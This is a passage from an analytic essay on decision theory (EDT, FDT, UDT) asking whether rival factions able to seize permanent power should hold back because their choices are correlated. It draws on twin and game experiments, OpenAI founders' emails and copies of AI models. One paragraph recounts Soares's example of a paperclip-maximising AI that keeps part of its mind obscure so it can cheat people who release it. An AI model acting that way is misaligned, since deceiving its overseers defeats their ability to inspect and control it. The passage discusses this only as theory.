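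In Finnveden's example of a shared procedure, a test may raise or lower the expected correlation between two people's choices, but it is 0.3 beforehand and on average 0.3 afterwards. In the example of a shared temperament, the correlation falls from 0.36 to zero whatever the faction learns. Finnveden's result excludes evidence of that kind, because he assumes that nothing one agent observes, apart from its own choice and the effects of that choice, is correlated with what the other does. A faction therefore has good reason to study how its rival reasons, but studying its own temperament will only weaken its case for restraint.

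Dependence can also run one way. Finnveden describes three people who can each pay $1 to give $3 to either of the others. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's, and Carol's about Alice's, each with a correlation of 0.5 and none in the other direction. Alice should help Carol, even though her choice is not evidence about what Carol will do. If Alice helps the person whose choice is evidence about hers, that is evidence that Bob will do the same, which for him means helping Alice. She gains 50 cents on average. This works because the three form a closed circle. With only two factions, the evidence has to run both ways. If the religious faction already knows what the secular one has done, it has no reason of this kind to hold back, even if the secular faction regarded its own choice as evidence about its rival.

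### Rivals who would hold back anyway

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on FDT, thinks people often overestimate how friendly followers of such theories are. He describes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which someone fills both boxes without predicting anything. A follower of FDT takes both, because the million is there whatever she does. She also defects in a single-round prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. She can be certain of the rock's move, but it doesn't depend on hers. Soares holds that she should cooperate only if the other side's choice depends on her own.

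Like the rock, a pacifist rival that would never seize power holds back whatever the other faction does. A faction facing such a rival scores 100 by seizing and 60 by holding back, so it should seize under CDT, EDT and FDT. The argument from correlation therefore gives less protection to peaceful factions than to calculating ones. If the religious faction holds back only because scripture requires it, its secular rival can count on that restraint, and correlation gives the rival no reason to hold back too.

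Soares allows an exception if the rock is only one of several opponents a person might meet. She should cooperate with the rock if most of the others cooperate only with people who would do so. Suppose a faction must choose one policy before it knows whether its rival is a pacifist or a conditional rival, which holds back only if it expects the faction to spare pacifists. If the faction would spare a pacifist, it scores 60 against either rival. If it would exploit one, it scores 100 against the pacifist and 20 against the conditional rival. Sparing pacifists is better if the conditional rival is more likely than the pacifist and can tell what the faction would do.

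Human factions are limited in what they can achieve by the need to tell what another agent would do. Finnveden distinguishes two ways of cooperating without causal influence in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. You might cooperate because you resemble the other player, or because you think they can predict you and will respond to what they predict. In Soares's main example, which is about prediction, people have built an AI that wants only paperclips, and they consider releasing it in exchange for half the universe. If they release it because it looks trustworthy and they guess there is a 50% chance that it will keep the deal, an AI that plans to cheat will get out just as easily, so it has no reason to keep the deal. The bargain works only if they understand the AI well enough to release it if it would keep the deal and not otherwise.

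Human factions cannot inspect each other this closely. The secular faction can read its rival's sermons and manifestos, but a rival planning to seize power would publish much the same ones as one that wasn't. Soares suggests that the AI could keep a small part of its mind obscure so that it can cheat people who don't notice, and a faction could do the same with a secret council. Dependence between factions' decisions therefore has to come mostly from resemblance. This kind of dependence can exist without inspection, as it does between Hofstadter's two schoolchildren, but each faction still needs some evidence that it exists before relying on it.

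Showing that one faction's decision depends on another's also takes evidence about that particular pair, because a correlation across many pairs isn't enough. Soares points out that people shown the designs of many AIs would probably approve the trustworthy ones more often, but this doesn't settle whether their decision about one particular AI depends on what that AI would do. Similarly, in the example of the cautious and bold factions, restraint by one faction is correlated with restraint by its rival across all pairs, but neither faction's choice varies with the other's within any one pair.

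### Partial similarity

One faction's decision can depend on another's without the two having everything in common. *Notes on Can you control the past* argues that cooperation in a single-round prisoner's dilemma requires another instance of your decision procedure, which is much smaller than your whole mind. A perfect copy of you would make the same absent-minded drawing as you, while somebody who shared only your way of deciding might draw something else and still make the same choice. The essay also claims that people meet such partial copies in real life. If so, the decisions of a religious and a secular faction could depend on each other despite centuries of separate history, as long as both factions approach this one problem in the same way.

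FDT has no agreed rule for procedures that match only in part. If two factions share nine of the ten steps by which they decide, a strict reader of FDT could treat the procedures as different and say that each faction should act as it would under CDT. A more generous reader could count nine-tenths of the correlation. It seems more sensible to ask which step differs. If the factions differ only in how they word the question, the difference hardly matters. If they differ at the last step, where one acts on the argument for restraint and the other looks for a way around it, the nine shared steps don't make one faction's decision depend on the other's.

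MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a simple physical cause that becomes slightly more complicated at each stage until it resembles a predictor. At some stage FDT's recommendation has to switch, and MacAskill finds it implausible that such a tiny change could matter so much. A faction's caution could go through similar stages. It might start as a mood, become a habit of waiting a day before doing anything irreversible, and end as a written doctrine with reasons attached. Under FDT, the mood doesn't count and the reasons do, but the habit is hard to classify. Giving the habit partial weight would avoid the sudden switch, but the faction would then need a way to measure how much reasoning the habit contains.

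It may also be unclear what procedure a group is following, because a group's behavior can be interpreted in even more ways than that of MacAskill's two calculators. An observer could describe the secular faction's procedure as a majority vote, as obedience to a chairwoman whose proposals always pass, or as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. All three descriptions might fit every decision the faction has ever made. If the religious faction obeys a single cleric who also picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, the two factions share a procedure under the third description but not under the first.

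One could discard descriptions that wrongly predict what the group does in new situations, such as a vote in which the chairwoman loses. That would help, but several descriptions might remain, and a faction could be tempted to choose whichever gives the answer it wants. EDT doesn't require knowing which procedure is the real one, because it uses only probabilities. But two factions with the same facts might still disagree about those probabilities, and a single decision would do little to show which was right.

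Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, doubts the idea of dependence itself. He questions the assumption that you are your algorithm, objecting that a copy of him is not him. If he is right, a faction that shares its rival's procedure still isn't deciding for its rival, and FDT needs another justification for treating the two choices as one. Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, has a more practical worry. An AI that knows its own source code could work out what follows logically if that code gives a certain output, but people don't know their source code, so he doesn't know how to apply theories of this kind to them. A faction knows even less about its own procedure, since much of it is spread among people who may not know why they defer to one another.

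### Committees and leaders

The way a faction makes decisions affects how closely its decisions can match its rival's. Suppose each faction has a council that decides by majority vote, and that the argument for restraint is equally likely to strike people of their generation as strong or weak. Each councillor votes for restraint with 60% probability if the argument seems strong and 40% if it seems weak, and the votes are otherwise independent. The correlation between one councillor's vote and that of a counterpart in the rival faction is only 0.04.

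Majority voting strengthens this slight similarity. A council of nine holds back 73% of the time if the argument seems strong and 27% of the time if it seems weak, so the correlation between the two councils' decisions is 0.22. With 101 members on each council, the correlation is about 0.92. If each faction instead has a single leader with the same inclinations as one councillor, the correlation stays at 0.04. Two broad movements may therefore match each other more closely than two autocrats do, even if their members are no more alike than the autocrats are.

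The advantage disappears if the councillors vote as a block or all follow one person. Under EDT, a straw poll can also remove much of the advantage, because a council that already knows how strong its members find the argument learns little more from the official vote. Under FDT, the correlation still counts if the argument seems strong or weak because both councils reason about it in the same way, but most of the correlation doesn't count if the argument's apparent strength depends on the mood of the times.

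A faction's leaders may not be the people who carry out its policy, so a council can vote for restraint and a general can seize power anyway. Huttegger thinks evidential and causal decision theory can still conflict after full deliberation only if an agent expects not to be fully effective, and a council with unreliable generals seems to fit that description. Its rival's generals may be much more obedient. The faction should therefore estimate the correlation between the two factions' actions, which may be lower than the correlation between their votes.

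A council can also give orders to its successors. Finnveden considers two people, Alice and Bob, who each choose an agent to act for them. Each agent can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can send an agent that never pays or one that reasons almost exactly like an agent Bob might send. The second agent would pay, because its choice is strong evidence about its counterpart's. But Alice thinks her own choice of agent is no evidence about what Bob or his agent will do, so if she follows EDT, she sends the agent that never pays.

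The similarity that matters is between whoever makes the binding decision on each side, at the time they make it. Suppose the two factions' generals trained at the same academy and would each hold back if left to decide, but the councils that write their orders have nothing in common. A council following EDT would order its general to seize power. To rely on the generals' similarity, a faction has to leave the decision to them.

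### Rivals who have not considered the argument

If a faction holds back because of the argument from correlation, its restraint is no evidence about a rival that has never considered the argument. This limits how high the correlation can be. Suppose the decisions of factions that have thought the argument through have a correlation of 0.8, while other factions hold back half the time for unrelated reasons. If there is a 30% chance that the rival has thought it through, the overall correlation is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. That is too low to justify restraint in the running example, where the chance would have to be at least 48%.

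A rival doesn't need to have heard of decision theory to reason the same way as the faction. Someone who asks "what if they are all thinking what I'm thinking?" has already begun the same reasoning. But if a rival follows a rule such as "do as you would be done by" out of habit, and would follow it whatever conclusion it reached by thinking the problem through, its decision doesn't depend on the faction's.

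Even rivals who have considered the argument may not respond to it alike. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) is sceptical that cooperation based on correlations with distant agents should guide what people do. He sketches a model of decision-making on which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. This would weaken the case for restraint between rival factions, which depends on each being correlated with the group whose values it opposes. If the religious faction's correlation is 0.7 with a friendly congregation abroad and 0.2 with its secular rival, only the 0.2 matters to the decision about seizing power. With a base rate of 0.5, seizing power then comes out ahead, 52 to 40.

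Different values could also lower the correlation if they lead each faction to describe its choice in terms that don't fit the other. A faction that wants its restraint to be evidence of what its rival will do can try to raise the correlation by ordinary causal means, such as publishing the argument for restraint where the rival's leaders will read it. Both factions are then more likely to consider the same question, though the rival may consider it carefully and still decide to seize power.

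## How strongly similar people, groups and AI systems decide alike

In the running example, a faction should hold back only if its correlation with its rival is at least 0.29 when rivals hold back 20% of the time, 0.38 when they hold back half the time, and 0.46 when they hold back 80% of the time. Nobody can repeatedly run a contest for the future to measure how often factions decide alike, so the evidence comes mostly from people playing small games for money. When two sides are equally likely to hold back, the correlation as defined here equals the ordinary correlation coefficient that psychologists report, so their figures are comparable to these thresholds.

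### Friends and strangers

Fourteen of Hofstadter's twenty friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15. With his payoffs, the threshold formula favours cooperation only if two players are more than 71% likely to choose the same way. Two friends picked at random had a 56% chance of having made the same choice, about what you would expect if each independently defected 70% of the time. The game therefore gives a rough base rate for cooperation, 30%, but no estimate of correlation. Measuring that would take many pairs of players, to see whether people cooperate more often when their partner does.

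The friends who cooperated also reasoned in different ways. Chris Morgan tossed a coin. The philosopher Dan Dennett said he would rather fall for a swindle than carry one out, and Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Hofstadter complained about getting the right answer "for the wrong reasons". None of these three would have been a reliable basis for predicting what the others would do.

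Yet the friends were predictable as a group. Of the first seven to reply, five defected and two cooperated. Hofstadter asked what could justify extrapolating from this to a final score of 14 to 6, which was the actual result. He then asked how much a player's own choice reveals about everybody else's. One friend, Scott Buresh, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and concluded that six or seven of the twenty would cooperate. He calculated that he would earn about three times as much by defecting against such a group, so he defected.

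Probability theory shows how much evidence Buresh's method can provide. Suppose a player has no idea how common cooperation is, and thinks every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. She should put the chance that any other player cooperates at two-thirds if she cooperates herself, and at one-third if she defects. Her choice therefore has a correlation of 0.33 with a stranger's, which is not far below the 0.38 that the running example needs. But the correlation comes entirely from her ignorance, and it falls to 1/(*n* + 3) once she has seen *n* other people choose. It would be 0.10 after the first seven replies and 0.04 after all twenty. A faction that knows how earlier factions behaved can learn little more about its rival by treating its own choice as one more case.

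Social projection is the tendency to expect others to choose as you do. Some psychologists think it explains why many people cooperate in games played only once. But it describes what players expect, so it doesn't show that their choices are correlated. As two strangers in separate rooms lean towards cooperating, each can become more confident that the other will cooperate too, even if their choices are unrelated.

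People also choose differently when they know what the other player has done. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky describe a prisoner's dilemma in which many subjects competed when they knew their opponent's move, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. A follower of EDT might do the same, because her choice is no longer evidence about a move she already knows. But Shafir and Tversky think people facing uncertainty often fail to consider each possibility in turn, and so miss that they would want to compete in every case. If they are right, an adviser could talk a faction out of restraint by going through the payoffs for each move its rival might make.

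Other experiments have tested whether people cooperate more with those who seem similar to them. *The Role of Perceived Similarity in Social Dilemmas* summarises the psychologist Ilan Fischer's 2009 hypothesis that people cooperate more when they think their partner is likelier to make the same choice, and less when the game's threshold is higher. The experiment published alongside the threshold formula tested both predictions on 504 students. Pairs sat side by side and guessed whether strings of symbols recorded a basketball player's shots or coin tosses. In the last six of twelve rounds, they could see each other's answers. Then they went to separate cubicles and played a single game.

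Some of the students played a prisoner's dilemma. When the payoffs made cooperating worthwhile only if partners had at least a 61% chance of making the same choice, 74% of the students cooperated, and when the threshold was 83%, only 44% did. Across both versions, cooperation was 65% among those who rated their partner's thinking as similar to their own and 47% among the rest. The students gave these ratings after they had chosen, so some may have been justifying their choice. The effect also does little to make partners match. If half the pairs felt similar and half did not, and both partners in each pair always felt the same way, the 18-point gap would produce a correlation of only about 0.03 between partners' choices.

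To study similarity between social groups, Koch, Dorrough and colleagues recruited 583 Americans from 30 groups, including Muslims, Democrats, conservatives and the upper class. Each person played a one-round prisoner's dilemma with a member of every group, knowing only the other player's membership in that group. People expected more cooperation from groups they saw as close to their own in social standing and in how conservative or progressive their beliefs were, and they also cooperated more with those groups. A religious and a secular faction would probably see their beliefs as far apart, so on this evidence each would expect little restraint from the other.

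These players were individual members of groups, and a faction that decides collectively may behave differently. If groups defect more often than individuals do, that would lower the base rate of restraint, and with it the correlation that the running example requires, but it wouldn't show how closely one group's decision follows another's.

### Twins

Identical twins are the closest thing to human copies. They share all their genes and usually grow up in the same home. If their separate decisions don't match closely enough to justify restraint, a general resemblance between two rival factions is unlikely to justify it.

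Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs play a prisoner's dilemma, and found that how often and how steadily the twins cooperated was related to whether they were identical or fraternal. This is weak evidence about correlation because the twins played with each other, and twins may care about each other and will meet again after the experiment. A faction that cared as much about its rival would not need an argument from correlation to decide against seizing power.

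Identical twins are also better at agreeing without discussion. In *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins*, children aged 7 to 13 answered questions both on their own and while trying to give the same answer as their partner. The 53 identical pairs agreed more than the 85 fraternal pairs or the 42 pairs of unrelated same-age children raised as siblings. But these partners were trying to match, whereas each rival faction would prefer to be the only one that seizes power.

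*Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* (Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues, 2015) provides a better measure because its twins did not knowingly play with each other. In 2006 the researchers brought Japanese twins to a conference hall, seated each pair on opposite sides of the room and assigned everyone to anonymous groups of four. Each person had 20 points and could keep them or put them into a common fund. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally, so someone who put in a point got back only 0.4 of it. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each person does better by keeping their own points, as in a prisoner's dilemma with more players. The twins decided how much to give without knowing what the others would give, and also stated what they would give for each possible average contribution.

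The correlation between identical twins' contributions was 0.05 when they didn't know what the others were giving, though with 98 pairs the true figure could plausibly have been as high as 0.25. The correlation was 0.21 when they knew that the others were giving most of their points.

In 2009 Hiraishi and colleagues repeated the experiment online, with 64 pairs of identical twins and a fund that doubled. This time they estimated how much of the variation in giving came from genes, shared upbringing, and everything else, including error. The shares for genes and upbringing add up to the expected correlation between identical twins. Hiraishi and colleagues also list similar estimates from earlier studies of other games.

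| Decision | Correlation between identical twins |
|---|---|
| Giving to a common fund, others' giving unknown (2006) | 0.05, measured |
| The same, when others give most of their points (2006) | 0.21, measured |
| Giving to a common fund, others' giving unknown (2009) | 0.32, estimated |
| The same, when others give most of their points (2009) | 0.41, estimated |
| Sending money to a stranger who may or may not return some | 0.18 in the United States, 0.32 in Sweden, estimated |
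| Returning money to a stranger who sent it | 0.29 in the United States, 0.34 in Sweden, estimated |
| Giving money to strangers | 0.31, estimated |
| Accepting or refusing a proposed split of money | 0.42, estimated |

The rows where others' giving is unknown are closest to the factions' problem. In those rows, people gave slightly more than a third of their points in both years. If rivals held back at that rate, the running example would need a correlation of about 0.34, so even the higher estimate for identical twins, 0.32, would fall short. That estimate is probably too high, because the statistical model cannot assign a negative share to genes or upbringing, which pushes its estimates up when the true values are small. For the 2006 data, the model implied a correlation of 0.11, but Hiraishi and colleagues measured 0.05 directly. When they used the 2006 results as a starting point for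 analysing the 2009 data, the 2009 estimate fell from 0.32 to 0.14.

Studies of trust disagree about whether genes matter. *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust* (Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma, 2014) bases its conclusion on a sample of 1,012 twins. In the experiment in *Trust is heritable, whereas distrust is not*, female twins decided either how much of their own money to send to another player or how much of the other player's money to take. Genes partly explained differences in how much they sent, but differences in how much they took were related to shared upbringing instead. Taking is closer to seizing power than sending is, so on this evidence rivals who came through the same schools and army might decide alike about seizing power, while rivals from different societies might not.

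Seventy-three people took part in both of the Japanese experiments. The correlation between what they gave in 2006 and about three years later, when they didn't know what others were giving, was 0.24. Christiano asked how long a copy of himself would have to live independently before he should defect against it. If this correlation applied to the running example, three years would be too long to justify cooperating. The comparison is imperfect because the later game took place online and paid more for contributing, and participants may have remembered what happened in the first one.

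Such figures may be low only because single decisions are noisy, and people's underlying dispositions may be much more alike. That doesn't help the factions, because each has to live with what its rival actually does, and a rival that shares its disposition but chooses on a whim is still unlikely to match it.

Twins show roughly the most similarity that genes and upbringing can produce, but two strangers can match far more closely than twins if they both solve the same problem, as Hofstadter's schoolchildren do with their division. Most people in these experiments were not working through an argument about correlation, so the low figures don't rule out a high correlation between factions that are. But the figures do mean that a faction should not assume a high correlation just because its rival's leaders have similar backgrounds and characters.

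### Why measured correlations overstate what a faction can use

Even the modest correlations in these studies are those an outsider would see between pairs of people. A faction knows things about itself and its situation that already account for part of the correlation, so its own decision tells it less about a rival's. Hofstadter unintentionally illustrates this when he imagines that Belknap County in New Hampshire and Modoc County in California have voted alike in many national elections. An outsider who knows only how Belknap voted could make a good guess about Modoc. But much of the resemblance would come from national events, such as a recession that turned both counties against the government. A Belknap voter who already knows about the recession learns much less about Modoc from her own vote.

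Suppose rivals live through either calm years, when 70% of factions hold back, or tense years, when 30% do. Across all years, factions hold back half the time, and the correlation between rivals is 0.45. At that overall rate, a faction in the running example needs a correlation of 0.38 to justify holding back. But part of the 0.45 arises because both rivals are always in the same kind of year, and every faction knows which kind it is in. Within either kind of year, the correlation is only about 0.35. That is enough in a tense year, when a faction needs 0.32, but not in a calm year, when it needs 0.44. A faction that relied on the overall figure would hold back in calm years, even though by its own scores it should seize power then.

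Researchers can create the same problem by combining different experiments. The two versions of the prisoner's dilemma in the student experiment had cooperation rates of 74% and 44%. If someone pooled equal numbers of pairs from each without recording which version they had played, the partners' choices would show a correlation of about 0.09 even if each partner had chosen independently. The players could not have used this correlation to predict their partners' choices, because they could see their payoffs and so already knew which version they were playing.

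Experience may also change how people choose. In the 2009 experiment, 37% of those who had taken part before gave nothing however much the others gave, compared with 21% of newcomers. Some of the difference may reflect who came back, since they had already been less generous in some of their earlier answers. But factions deciding about permanent control will have thought about the problem for much longer than students in a laboratory, so the students' first reactions may be a poor guide to what the factions conclude.

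The gap is even wider for a faction that follows FDT, because it can count only the part of the correlation that comes from shared reasoning. None of these experiments separates that part from the rest.

### Rivals who feared the same dictatorship

Emails between founders of OpenAI show rivals thinking alike about control of a powerful technology. In May 2015, before the company existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Google owned DeepMind, an AI laboratory led by Demis Hassabis. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk writing in 2016 that it would be very bad if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

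By 2017 the founders wanted to turn OpenAI, then a nonprofit, into a business that could raise billions of dollars. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. In an email that September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He proposed a board on which he would have a quarter of the influence. It might grow to sixteen people if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world".

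A week later, two of the other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk that they had been wrong to nearly accept the structure, because it gave him a path to absolute control over artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that could do roughly whatever people can. They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that he feared Hassabis might create one. They shared that fear, so they thought it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but they doubted that his intentions would last once the company made real progress. He replied nine minutes later that this was the final straw and that discussions were over.

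The shared fear did lead to some restraint. Sutskever and Brockman turned down an arrangement they thought offered their best chance of success, because it would have given one person too much power. The following January, Brockman wrote that it does not matter who wins if everyone dies, and that the team was not willing to destroy the world in a close race.

Fear of rivals also led to more contenders. OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of Google, and Brockman's email about not racing to destruction also set out a plan to grow from about 40 people to 900 in four years. Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, saying he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, his car company, and in 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI. The emails explain why the founders could not agree, but they do not establish why Musk started xAI. OpenAI also chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, so the selection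 favours its side.

This case shows how people can reason alike without reaching restraint, though it doesn't test the running example, because starting a company is not the same as seizing control of the future. If each side follows the rule "make sure nobody dangerous gets there first", and each looks dangerous to the others, they will all compete. Sutskever and Brockman objected that too much power in one person's hands is dangerous. The argument for restraint depends on a different idea, that one's own restraint is evidence that a rival will hold back. A faction should ask what its rival's similar fears have led the rival to do so far before counting those fears in favour of restraint.

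### Copies of an AI system

Copies of an AI model can be much more alike than twins because they run the same program. If two copies receive exactly the same input and nothing in the program is random, they give the same answer, and the correlation between them is 1. Rival factions would rarely use copies under those conditions, because each would give its copy different instructions. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so even one copy can answer the same question in two ways.

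When a model's answers are partly random, the correlation between its copies depends on what the factions already know. Suppose a model recommends restraint either 90% or 10% of the time, and the factions consider both rates equally likely. Two copies that answer independently then have a correlation of 0.64. After a faction has asked its copy the question a hundred times, it knows which way the model leans, and it learns almost nothing about the rival copy's answer by asking again. This matters less under functional decision theory (FDT), because the shared program produces the leaning. A copy can therefore treat itself as choosing how often all the copies recommend restraint, much like superrational players who choose the same probabilities and then randomize independently.

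When two AI systems are similar but not identical, someone could measure how similar they are and tell them. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) proposes a setup in which two players each submit a policy for an agent to follow in a game such as the prisoner's dilemma. Before the agents act, each receives credible information, perhaps from a mediator, about how similarly the two policies make this particular decision. In earlier proposals, the agents could read each other's full programs, which is much harder to make use of than a single measure of similarity. The paper mentions no successful attempt to train general-purpose systems such as neural networks under those earlier conditions.

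This can support cooperation. Suppose each faction submits the policy "hold back if the other policy is similar, and seize if it isn't". If the measure works perfectly, both hold back and get 60. A faction could cheat by submitting a policy that always seizes, but that makes the policies less similar, which the rival's agent may notice. With the usual scores, cheating gets 100 if the rival's agent doesn't notice and 20 if it does, so cheating is worse on average than cooperating if the chance of being noticed is above one half.

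This works even for factions that follow CDT, because the policy a faction submits affects the information its rival receives. The argument no longer relies on one choice being evidence of another choice that it cannot affect. It does require a mediator both sides trust and a measure of similarity neither can fool. That measure has to compare how the systems make this decision, rather than how they write or what they know.

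### Factions with the same adviser

Factions led by people might also become more alike by consulting the same AI model. Suppose the advice that two factions receive has a correlation of 0.8, and each faction independently follows it with the same probability, otherwise deciding for unrelated reasons. The correlation between their decisions is then 0.8 times the square of that probability. This is 0.2 if each follows the advice half the time and 0.39 if each follows it 70% of the time. A correlation of 0.39 is just enough for the running example when rivals hold back half the time.

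The advice may be less similar than the models giving it. Each faction would ask how to secure its own kind of future, religious or secular, and might retrain its copy to be more loyal to its values. Both copies could still recognise that the rivals they advise face the same problem, but a copy that has learned to look only for ways to win might describe the choice in terms that don't fit the other side.

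A faction usually reads the advice before it acts. If the adviser recommends restraint, the faction can infer that its rival has probably received the same recommendation, but it still has to decide whether to follow it. If its own obedience is no evidence that the rival will obey, even EDT favors ignoring the advice and seizing power. The shared adviser therefore supports restraint only if the factions also decide in similar ways whether to listen to it, or if both have handed the final decision to the model. In the second case, the relevant correlation is between the two copies of the model, and the people in charge can no longer reconsider.

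Rivals who share an adviser also get the same mistaken advice. If the model wrongly predicts that a fight would be quick and bloodless, it may recommend that both factions seize power, and the more closely they follow that advice, the more likely they are to end up with 20 each.

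## When one faction already has the lead

Suppose the secular faction could take control tomorrow and knows that the religious faction has no means to do so. The secular faction then has a lead, meaning it could seize control before any rival. Like a pacifist, the religious faction will not seize power whatever the secular faction does, so CDT, EDT and FDT all favour seizing power, which is worth 100 to the secular faction, over sharing the future, which is worth 60.

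This is an old problem for theories that base morality on an agreement that even selfish people would sign. *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, points out that a king might refuse to sign because he gains by oppressing many people and almost nobody can oppress him. Christiano's questions about a confederate who has no similar opportunity, or whose choice is already visible, raise the same difficulty. A leading faction's rival may never have had the means to seize power, or may have publicly dismantled them.

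Oesterheld illustrates his claim that "lack of knowledge is evidential power" with a story about a game like Hofstadter's. A player is about to mail a postcard with her choice to cooperate when the postal worker, whose predictions are almost always right, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so she has no evidential reason to cooperate. The same would be true if he had predicted that all 19 would cooperate. He has been giving every player such a prediction, so nearly all of them defect, and they end up poorer than if he had kept quiet.

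The case for restraint can fail even if the leader isn't certain of its lead. With a correlation of 0.6 and a base rate of 0.5, restraint is 14 points better than seizing power under EDT if the rival is also able to seize it, and 40 points worse if the rival isn't. Restraint is therefore better only if the leader thinks there is less than a 26% chance that its rival is unable to seize power. Even a faction facing an exact copy of itself should seize power if it is more than 50% sure that the copy can't.

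### Choosing a policy before anyone knows who will lead

The philosopher John Rawls answered problems like the king's with the veil of ignorance, which Christiano also invoked. Updateless decision theory (UDT) puts an agent behind a similar veil but lets it keep its own values, so the agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its position.

Wei Dai described the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which he posted on LessWrong in August 2009. He asks readers to put themselves in the place of an AI's decision algorithm. It can read its own source code, S, and a string of data, X, that contains all its memories and observations. It has to choose an output, Y. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out how the choice works. Before looking at any input, the agent considers every possible policy *f*, meaning every way of assigning outputs to inputs,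 and gives each one a score:

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) U(*E*).

Here U(*E*) is the value of a possible course of events *E*, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent follows policy *f*. The agent picks the policy with the highest score. When the input arrives, the agent takes the action that policy assigns to it, without recalculating.

The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gains you nothing, but before the toss a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average. A follower of UDT pays. *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that followers of CDT and EDT refuse,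 although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

For the two factions, the input is the news of who leads. Suppose each originally had an even chance.

| Policy that both factions follow | Score if this faction leads | Score if the rival leads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader seizes | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| The leader shares | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Sharing is the better policy for each faction by its own values, so a leader that follows UDT shares. A leader that updates on its position compares only the two numbers in the middle column, 100 and 60.

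The advantage of sharing is small because the weaker faction can't resist, so there is no fight to avoid. When both factions could seize power, most of the case for restraint came from the damage they would do by fighting. Here, only the gain from compromise is left. If a faction's original chance of leading was *q*, the policy of seizing is worth 10 + 90*q* to it, which exceeds the 60 it would get from an equal split once *q* is above about 56%. A faction that was always 70% likely to lead expects 73 from seizing, so even under UDT it has no reason to accept an equal split.

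The favourite might still accept an unequal settlement. Suppose the factions can shift points between them, so that any settlement gives them 120 in total. The policy of seizing, which lets the leader take everything, gives them an expected total of only 110 (73 for the favourite and 37 for the other faction). A settlement of 78 for the favourite and 42 for the other would leave each five points better off.

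The table also assumes that both factions follow the same policy. If the religious faction would seize power whenever it led, whatever its rival's policy, then the secular faction gains nothing from a policy of sharing and gives up 40 points whenever it leads. UDT's case for sharing therefore still depends on a correlation, but between policies instead of acts. This correlation is how much more likely the rival is to share if it leads, given that this faction would share if it led. The expected loss from a policy of sharing is 40*q* points, and the expected gain is 50(1 − *q*) points multiplied by the correlation. The correlation must therefore be greater than 0.8*q*/(1 − *q*) for the gain to exceed the loss.

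| Original chance of leading | Correlation needed for an equal split |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 |
| 33% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 56% | 1.00 |

With even odds, the factions need a correlation of 0.8, more than twice the 0.38 they needed when both could seize power and the base rate was 0.5. In counterfactual mugging, the prize is a hundred times the payment, so a correlation of just over 0.01 between your policy and the prediction is enough. Someone could consistently hand over the $100 and still seize power in the running example, because holding back there means giving up 40 points for a chance at 50, which is a much worse trade.

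### How far back to step

The original odds depend on when we suppose the faction chose its policy. For example, the factions might have been evenly matched thirty years ago, the secular faction a 70% favourite ten years ago, and its lead certain now. If we suppose it chose its policy thirty years ago, it should share power equally, but if we suppose it chose ten years ago, it should seize power unless its rival would settle for less than half.

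The agent in McAllister's formula starts with no input at all, but a faction has no such starting point. Its founders already knew which country they lived in and roughly how rich it was. The faction could reason from an earlier point, before it had any particular values, but then it could no longer ask which policy serves those values best and would have to give weight to everybody's. It would then hold back out of impartiality, and the argument from correlation is meant to work without assuming impartiality.

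Oesterheld defends UDT by appeal to commitment. If you expect to face problems like counterfactual mugging, you do better by committing in advance to pay. You can't foresee every such problem, so it is simpler to make one general commitment to do whatever you would have committed to. That commitment protects you only against information you receive later. Oesterheld thinks someone who had reasoned correctly all along would pay even without a specific commitment. He also mentions justifications that apply to people who had never considered a commitment, but he calls them less obvious and not well established. A leader that first hears of UDT after taking the lead can therefore reply that it never made the commitment.

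He uses an example about cake to show why someone would want to withdraw. Two people will each receive two buttons for a distant cake machine, and each can press only one. The first button sends some cake to the person who presses it, and the second sends 20% more cake to the other person. One of them likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. They don't yet know which flavour the machine makes.

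Suppose the smaller portion is ten slices, and each person values a slice at 2 if it is their preferred flavour and 1 if it is not. Each can expect 15 if both send cake to themselves, and 18 if both send it to each other. If both send everything to whoever likes the flavour more, that person gets 22 slices worth 2 each and the other gets none. Each can then expect 22 on average, so this is the best plan. Then they learn that the machine makes vanilla. The strawberry lover now gets nothing from the plan and would prefer either alternative. A leader that once favoured sharing is in a similar position, because learning that it is ahead has made the agreed policy worse for it than some other policy.

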